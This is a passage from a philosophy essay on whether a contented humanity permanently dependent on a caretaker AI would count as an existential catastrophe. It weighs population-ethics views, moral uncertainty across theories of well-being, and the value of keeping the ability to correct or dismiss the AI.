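The size of the loss depends on whether we count the welfare humanity could have had beyond the Earth. Parfit argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because only the first would cut off the rest of history. He was thinking of the billion years or more for which the Earth will remain habitable. A contented, dependent humanity would have all of those years, so by Parfit's reckoning it would keep nearly everything whose loss makes extinction so bad. Its future is a disaster only when we compare it with that of a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies.

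### Would a dependent humanity have to stay on Earth?

The argument assumes that people who depend on AI never leave. That would be true in some versions of permanent stagnation, Bostrom's term for never reaching technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or keep collapsing and recovering until humanity died out. Progress might level off, perhaps somewhat above today's technology but far below what is possible. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A caretaker AI could have the same effect if its makers told it to keep life as people like it.

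Dependence doesn't require this, though. An AI that can run hospitals, courts and laboratories could presumably build spacecraft and look after people on other planets as well as it did on Earth. There might then be 10³² contented, dependent lives, and a hedonist who held the total view would think no welfare had been lost. If the AI's care were permanent, it would eventually have to do something like this, because the brightening sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in around a billion years.

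The AI could also create happy beings who were not human. Greaves writes that it need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if another species or an artificial intelligence replaced us, provided that the successors were also intelligent and sentient. She adds that even if an AI without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of beings with high welfare. If that is right, an AI that did the same and also kept ten billion humans contented would be no worse.

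On the total view, the value of a future with a caretaker AI depends on whether the AI fills the universe with good lives, which it could do while humanity remained dependent on it. If independent people had a 30% chance of settling the reachable universe and a caretaker AI had a 50% chance, a total welfarist should choose the caretaker, provided the lives were equally good.

An AI caretaker may be less likely than independent people to settle other galaxies, because "look after humanity" is most naturally an instruction about people who exist, and people with pleasant lives may not care whether there are more people elsewhere. The AI could satisfy every wish on Earth and leave the rest of the universe empty. Independent people might leave it empty too, but their descendants could change their minds and build the ships themselves, while descendants who depended on AI would have to ask it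 to build them. A welfarist can therefore value independence as a way of keeping settlement possible, without thinking it good in itself.

### Which missing lives count?

The total view is one of several views in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. The average view ranks them by average well-being, so extra people make an outcome better only if they raise the average. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its well-being is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it is below. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or would exist anyway.

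In one possible future, 10¹⁶ people live on Earth, contented and dependent on AI, at +4 on the invented scale used earlier. In another, an independent humanity settles the stars, and 10³² people live slightly more troubled lives at +3.

| View | Contented dependence on Earth | Independent and settled | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10³² | Settled |
| Average | 4 | 3 | Dependence |
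| Critical level of 2 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10³² | Settled |
| Critical level of 3.5 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | −5 × 10³¹ | Dependence |
| Person-affecting | Depends on the people already alive | Depends on the people already alive | Whichever is better for them |

All five rows use the same theory of well-being, so a hedonist could accept any of them. A welfarist who calls contented dependence a catastrophe because fewer people would ever live relies on a view about population as much as on welfarism.

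Each view also has a consequence that is hard to accept. On the total view, the settled future is better even if its people are barely better off than if they had never lived. At +0.001 each, 10³² lives still contain far more total welfare than contented dependence. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, a future with one ecstatic person is better than one with ten billion people who are almost as happy. With a critical level of 3.5, settling the universe with people who are glad to be alive is much worse than leaving it empty.

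Variable-value views combine total and average well-being. On typical versions, extra lives count for less as the population grows, so at a population of 10¹⁶ these views would already give much the same results as the average view.

On a person-affecting view, the missing lives are no loss, because the people who would have lived them never exist and so are not worse off. Surprisingly, the view also implies that people born into contented dependence cannot complain of being worse off, even if it leaves them at a welfare level of +4 and an independent humanity would have reached +9 by 2300. As with the girl who could have become an engineer, the two histories soon contain different people, so those born into dependence would not otherwise have been at +9.

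Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It removes the earlier objection that dependence leaves later generations less happy than they could have been, and the objection that there are too few of them. But it seems to rule out valid objections too. A government might bury poisonous waste that makes everyone ill three centuries later, under a policy that also changes who is born. If the people who fall ill still have lives worth living, the view implies that the policy is no worse for them. Many philosophers, including Parfit, have rejected this simple version of the view for that reason.

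On the person-affecting view, the only people left to consider are those alive when dependence begins. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of roughly six billion people. He thought this would be a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Contented dependence takes no years from the people alive when it begins, and the AI's medicine would probably give them more, so the person-affecting view so far favours it.

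### A stake for people already alive

Bostrom replies that people now living may have far more to lose than 40 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to give them less than, say, a 1% chance of surviving until humanity settles space, since a breakthrough could halt or reverse ageing within their lifetimes. They might then live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. He adds in a later paper that the amount of life available to minds that need not die is proportional to the resources they control, so how humanity uses the stars matters even on a person-affecting view.

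A man whose pleasure stays at +4 a year until he dies at 120 has a total of 480. A 1% chance of a billion years at the same level has an expected total of 40 million. If pleasure simply adds up, he should much prefer that chance, and a dependence that rules it out deprives him of a great deal.

Bostrom recognizes that this depends on whether each extra year or star is worth as much as the last. Money brings diminishing returns, and he remarks that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of more modest means. He replies that advanced technology might offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, and that nobody has shown that the value of longer life or greater mental powers must fall off sharply. Someone who would choose Haydn's 77 years over an oyster's endless, mildly pleasant life may still doubt that a billion years would be worth so much more to her than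 a hundred.

Even if Bostrom is right about long lives, an AI caretaker might provide them. If it could cure ageing and divide the galaxies among the people in its care, each of them would have what he describes without knowing how the AI did it.

His argument can also be a reason to hand over to AI sooner. He says that someone who holds the person-affecting view has to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age in the meantime will miss the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI would cure ageing ten years earlier than people could on their own, several hundred million people could lose their chance of a very long life during the wait. Someone who holds the view would have to weigh that loss against whatever independence is worth to those who survive.

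### How far short can a good future fall?

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that a future can be wonderful by present standards and still have only a tiny fraction of the value it might have had. Lives that are never lived are the plainest example of this loss. He supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if we survive, the future will be only 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, so expected value would rise by 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

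MacAskill lists both extinction and permanent disempowerment among the catastrophes that leave the future almost worthless. But a contented, dependent humanity seems to belong with the futures in which humanity survives and life is less good than it could be, since its people are doing well.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, explains how much a total welfarist would demand. We could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Filling every galaxy would not be enough either, because some ways of using resources probably produce far more value than most others. For a hedonist the best use may be hedonium, which on the invented figures used earlier gives 20,000 points for every 4 from a contented human. Caretakers who settled every galaxy with contented people would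 then achieve 0.02% of the possible value. Independent people who settled every galaxy and lived much as we do would do no better by that standard.

People in such a future might never notice that anything was missing. The essay observes that hardly anyone today finds it intuitive that a larger society would be better, and that future people could engineer their own and their children's preferences until they were very satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". An AI could also engineer those preferences for them. A total welfarist can agree that everyone's life is going well and still call the arrangement a disaster, because total welfare could have been far higher.

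Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one low score makes the total value low. In their simplest model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. The average factor is then 0.5, but the average product of five factors is about 0.03. A pluralist might give contented dependence 0.9 for each of happiness, security, friendship and equality, and 0.05 for self-government. Those scores average 0.73, but their product is about 0.03.

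Multiplying instead of adding makes an enormous difference, so it needs a good argument. The essay's example is a life that is excellent except for severe depression, which may be closer in value to an ordinary life than to the best ones. That is plausible because depression spoils a person's enjoyment of everything else. Lacking a say in government seems less likely to ruin friendships and dinners in the same way, and a pluralist could reasonably keep adding.

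Describing a future's value as a fraction of the best possible value can also mislead. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best must be hollow or neutral. Our own world, with its pain and harm removed, might be worth no more than that. The 10¹⁶ people in contented dependence would still have whole lives, with friends and children, and the existence of other galaxies would not make those lives any worse.

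### Should numbers this large decide the matter?

In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) objects that the usual definitions of existential catastrophe include a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies. If everyone came to reject the total view and saw no need to expand, that change of mind would also count as a catastrophe. Arepo favours views like the total view but thinks the terms should not assume them. This is a fair objection to calling contented dependence a catastrophe without saying which view of population makes it one.

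Another complaint is that the figures ignore the other dangers humanity faces. David Thorstad, whose views are the subject of the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, has criticised estimates of the stakes for leaving out this background risk. Suppose an independent humanity has a 1% chance of destroying itself every century, for ever. It will last another hundred centuries on average, which makes about 10¹¹ lives if a billion people are alive at a time. If the AI removes the danger, contented dependence gets the full 10¹⁶ lives, so the total welfarist should prefer it by a factor of 100,000.

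She can reply that the risk will not stay at 1%. On what Thorstad and others call the time of perils hypothesis, the danger is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. One reason, which Bostrom gives, is that once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on a single planet cannot kill everyone. If reaching that point took 2,000 years and the risk stayed at 1% a century until then, humanity would have about an 82% chance of getting there. But a war or a hostile AI might reach one colony from another, so spreading out may not make people as safe as he hopes.

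With numbers this large, the hypothesis doesn't need to be likely to matter. If independent people had a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the universe, the expected number of lives would be 10²³, ten million times as many as in contented dependence. A welfarist who reasons this way is no longer relying on what will probably happen. Bostrom himself acknowledges unresolved problems with very small chances and infinite values.

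Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of the common-sense utopia described earlier with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use, the gamble is vastly better, although it almost certainly kills everyone. They point out that a moral theory could imply that the gamble is better but that taking it is wrong. Most people will think that even ranking it higher is a mistake.

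The obvious remedy is to cap how much value there can be. Capping the value of the whole universe makes little difference, because the universe is probably so large, and holds so many other civilisations, that anything humanity adds is tiny by comparison. Each extra life therefore still counts about as much as the one before. Capping the value that humanity itself can add works better. If a hundred billion happy people on Earth are enough to get most of the way to that cap, contented dependence might get most of the way too, and settling the empty galaxies would add very little.

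Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how a view with such a ceiling should treat suffering. If it limits good and bad separately, even a tiny share of suffering becomes decisive. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars that used one part in 10²² of its resources for bad ends would contain a star system's worth of misery. On their assumptions, that would cancel more than half of the greatest value humanity could add. They take this as a sign that the view is too demanding. The view would favour contented dependence, however, because a few billion carefully looked-after people might come much closer to having no misery than a universe full of independent people.

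If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a small change can count for too much. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would take the future from being as bad as extinction to being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange, and also think that limits on humanity's own contribution conflict with plausible principles about risk. They conclude that views on which a good future is easy to reach are probably false.

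Their objections are serious, but so is the objection to a theory that ranks a gamble almost certain to end in extinction above a guaranteed utopia. A welfarist who can't accept that ranking has to limit how much weight she gives to vast numbers or to tiny chances, and she may then be unable to say that a happy humanity on Earth has lost nearly everything.

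## What follows if we do not know which theory of well-being is true?

If a welfarist refuses to gamble with extinction even though her theory ranks the gamble above a guaranteed utopia, she must have some doubts about the theory. Most people should have doubts about their own theories, as Crisp's changes of mind about hedonism suggest. Someone with such doubts still has to decide whether to want or avoid contented dependence on AI.

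In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend treating doubts about value like doubts about the weather. Each theory a person takes seriously gives her reasons for or against an option, and the strength of those reasons is the option's choiceworthiness under that theory. On their view, she should multiply each of these values by her credence in the theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true), add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

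MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to put a probability on hedonism, even though no chance event will make it true or false. They compare it to the thousandth digit of π, which isn't a matter of chance either. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

### Weighing the theories

Suppose a woman gives 60% credence to a form of hedonism and 40% to a form of pluralism. An independent future is worth 100 points on both theories. Contented dependence on AI is also worth 100 on the hedonist theory, but only 40 on the pluralist one. The expected loss from dependence is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 60 = 24 points, so she should prefer independence even though she thinks hedonism is probably true.

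This has the same freebie problem as the experience machine surveys. She would prefer independence even if she gave pluralism only a 1% chance of being true, because the hedonist has no preference. The credences matter more if he prefers one option. Suppose he expects independent people to be anxious and quarrelsome, and so scores dependence at 120.

| Credence in pluralism | Expected loss if the hedonist sees no difference | Expected loss if he prefers dependence by 20 |
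|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | −12 (a gain) |
| 25% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 24 | 12 |
| 60% | 36 | 28 |

Now she should choose independence only if she gives pluralism more than 25%.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that no theory of well-being counts knowledge or other objective goods as bad for a person in themselves. Someone who is unsure whether these goods benefit people in themselves should therefore give them some weight. Someone who doubts step 1 of the welfarist case should also give some weight to goods that benefit nobody. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases his ethics of the future on a commitment to humanity's future as a shared project. For Adams, the shape of human history matters as well as people's quality of life at any one time. A welfarist who thinks he might be right has a reason to avoid dependence that welfarism doesn't give her.

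That reason may not be decisive. Some philosophers have argued that anyone unsure whether animals matter should give up meat, because nobody thinks it wrong to eat vegetables. MacAskill and colleagues reply that buying meat from animals with good lives causes more such animals to exist, and on some views it is wrong not to buy it. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) also warns against drawing practical conclusions straight from moral uncertainty. Keeping humanity independent could also have downsides that are very serious on some theories.

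A simpler rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule ignores how much is at stake on each theory, and that its answer depends on how one divides up the theories. The woman in the example gives hedonism a 60% chance of being true and pluralism 40%. If she learns that hedonists disagree about whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude, and gives each version 30%, pluralism becomes the theory she thinks most likely, even though she has learnt nothing that makes it more plausible.

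### Are the points the same size?

The calculation assumes that a point on a hedonist's scale is worth as much as a point on a pluralist's, and some philosophers think this comparison makes no sense. We can put numbers on a single theory by looking at how it ranks gambles. If it ranks a guaranteed life at +4 as equal to a coin toss between lives at 0 and +8, then the step from 0 to 4 is as big as the step from 4 to 8. But multiplying all the theory's numbers by ten leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged, so we can't use the ranking to determine how big a point is, or whether it equals a point on another theory.

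MacAskill and colleagues answer that some comparisons are obvious. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count surely put the same value on saving a human life. In another of their examples, Abel is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but knows how he would trade one for the other if both did. He can use that exchange rate to compare the theory that only pleasure has value with the theory that only accomplishment does. Beth can't make this comparison, because she thinks that even if both had value, nobody could weigh one against the other.

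Someone less sure than Abel has to choose how to compare value across theories, and different choices give different answers. Suppose people are equally happy in both futures. If the pluralist scores independence at 100 and dependence at 40, she must value happiness at 40 and everything else at 60, whereas the hedonist values the same happiness at 100. She might instead agree with him that the happiness is worth 100, and add 150 for self-government, achievement and the rest. Dependence would still keep 40% of the value, but the loss would be 150 points instead of 60, and the expected loss at 40% credence in pluralism would rise from 24 to 60.

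If the theories can't be compared at all, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving them equal influence by rescaling them so that the scores each one gives to the available options have the same variance. With only two options, the gap between them is then the same size on every theory, so the option favored by the more likely theory wins. A woman with 60% credence in a form of hedonism that favors dependence should therefore choose dependence, even though independence was ahead by 12 points on the original figures.

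Comparing theories can also let one with enormous stakes determine the choice. Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, imagines a policy that would raise the population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a point of total well-being counts the same as a point of average well-being, someone should reject the policy only if she is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. In the same way, a slight credence in the total view could let the number of people in other galaxies decide whether she should accept dependence on AI, whatever she thought of self-government. MacAskill and colleagues admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution to the general problem, which also arises with tiny chances of astronomically good outcomes.

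### The genie's offer

Bostrom argues for caution without needing exact scores. He imagines a completely reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. He thinks that even if everyone agreed on a wish, they would face a serious existential risk, because the future they chose could be dismally flawed and yet look like the best one at the time. Since the genie is reliable, the danger comes entirely from people's mistakes about what is good. Contented dependence on a perfectly reliable AI is much like such a wish. A generation of hedonists could ask for it and get exactly what they wanted, but be wrong about well-being.

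Bostrom counts a future as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if nothing about it is in fact bad. Greaves defines a catastrophe by the value it destroys, so someone who doesn't know what has value could foresee the whole future and still not know whether it contained a catastrophe.

Bostrom compares this case to a loss of biodiversity that affects nobody. If we are unsure whether the loss would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have a reason to prevent it. Contented dependence is different because it might be very good, especially compared with a world where many people are hungry or ill. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to reject it.

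A better argument against contented dependence is that it closes off options. Bostrom thinks that we may be confused about what is valuable, and unable even to imagine the best futures. If so, keeping and improving our ability to recognise value and steer towards it matters a great deal. He hopes that humanity will gain knowledge, judgement, technology and the ability to cooperate without corrupting its values. Contented dependence would provide the technology, but people would lose much of the knowledge and judgement, and would no longer do any of the steering.

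If a hedonist chose permanent dependence on AI and pluralism was true, people couldn't correct the mistake and probably wouldn't look for it. MacAskill and colleagues list slavery and the subjection of women among the wrongs that past generations committed partly because of false moral views, and say they would be extremely surprised if ours were the first generation to get morality even broadly right. Enslaved people revolted and women campaigned for the vote, which forced others to think again. Contented people would have no complaint to make them look for a mistake. Bostrom says that we can't rely on fixing problems as they appear when there is no opportunity to learn from failure.

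### What is waiting worth?

MacAskill and colleagues show how to calculate the value of learning more about a moral question. The reasoning is the same as for an ice-cream seller, who should pay for a weather forecast only if it might change his mind about renting a stall.

Suppose a man is 85% sure of the hedonism on which dependence is worth 120, and 15% sure of the pluralism on which it is worth 40. Independence is worth 100 on both. If he has to choose today, he should choose dependence, which has an expected value of 0.85 × 120 + 0.15 × 40 = 108. But if humanity could first spend a century finding out which theory was true, it would choose dependence if hedonism was true and independence if pluralism was. The expected value would then be 0.85 × 120 + 0.15 × 100 = 117. Waiting is therefore worth up to 9 points to him, even though he would choose dependence today. The delay itself would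 lose little value, as in Bostrom's argument about settling the galaxies.

Waiting is worth 9 points only if people would find the right answer and act on it. If a century of research identified the true theory only 90% of the time, waiting would be worth 6.4 points, and at 75% it would be worth 2.5. Below about 65% it would be worth nothing, because the man should choose dependence whatever the researchers concluded. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its income on the question of what we ought to do, so independent people might not learn much in a century. Bostrom's argument concerns a future humanity with great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely". People who kept their powers and used them foolishly might end up in a worse state than contented dependence.

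Waiting also risks disasters that the AI would have prevented. A 1% chance that humanity destroyed itself during the century would lose the man about 1 of his 9 points. If the chance were above about 8%, he should accept the AI's care at once. Bostrom cites an informal 2008 poll, mainly of academic experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. He cautions that the respondents may not represent wider expert opinion, but by their estimate the man shouldn't wait. Waiting would also leave people to die or suffer when the AI could have helped them.

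These losses would be much smaller if people could have the AI's care without making it permanent. The AI could run the hospitals and guard against engineered plagues while people went on teaching medicine to their children and kept the power to dismiss it. The man would then get much of the extra happiness while humanity was still deciding. His uncertainty is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose making the care permanent than to oppose the care itself. But the care might become permanent anyway if people stopped bothering to learn. Bostrom also warns that any authority able to monitor the whole world would bring existential risks of its own. An AI that could prevent every disaster might also be hard to dismiss.

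### Could the AI find out for us?

A defender of dependence could reply that humans needn't do the research themselves, because an AI that does all of humanity's science might also be better than people at ethics. If it concluded that self-government was valuable, it could teach people to govern themselves again. Bostrom himself expects a technologically mature civilisation to use the advice of superintelligent machines to foresee dangers.

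This works only if the AI's makers have told it to look for the answer and act on it. An AI whose only task is to keep people contented has no reason to do either. An AI with the wider instructions would be much safer to wish for, because it would end people's dependence if it found a good reason to. But people who had forgotten how to argue about such things couldn't check its conclusions. MacAskill and colleagues count both experience and argument as evidence about morality. An AI that felt nothing would have to rely on what people told it about what it is like to run a hospital or a country, and eventually nobody alive would have done either.

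Refusing the AI's care could also be a mistake. If hedonism is true and humanity turns dependence down for ever, it gives up 20 points and gains nothing. A permanent ban would therefore be as much of a gamble on one theory as permanent dependence. People who decline for now can still accept later, but permanent dependence can't be reversed. This is a good reason to postpone the decision, though a weaker one if the offer might lapse, and postponing doesn't help someone with a fatal illness that only the AI could cure.

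### What can a convinced hedonist accept?

The calculations make no difference to a hedonist who is certain of hedonism, because a theory with zero credence adds nothing to the total. MacAskill and colleagues think it is a mistake to give zero credence to even very implausible moral theories, since that means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind.

Even a hedonist who is certain of her theory can accept most of Bostrom's argument, because she may not know things that matter by her own standard, such as whether hedonium would feel anything or whether people who live at +4 could reach +9. If humanity committed itself permanently before anyone knew, it might miss most of the pleasure it could have had, and people contented at +4 would not complain. So she too could ask the genie for the wrong thing. But she need not agree that humans have to find the answers themselves.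 If the AI kept studying pleasure and improved people's lives as it learnt, she would want humans to stay in control only if she doubted that the AI would keep doing so.
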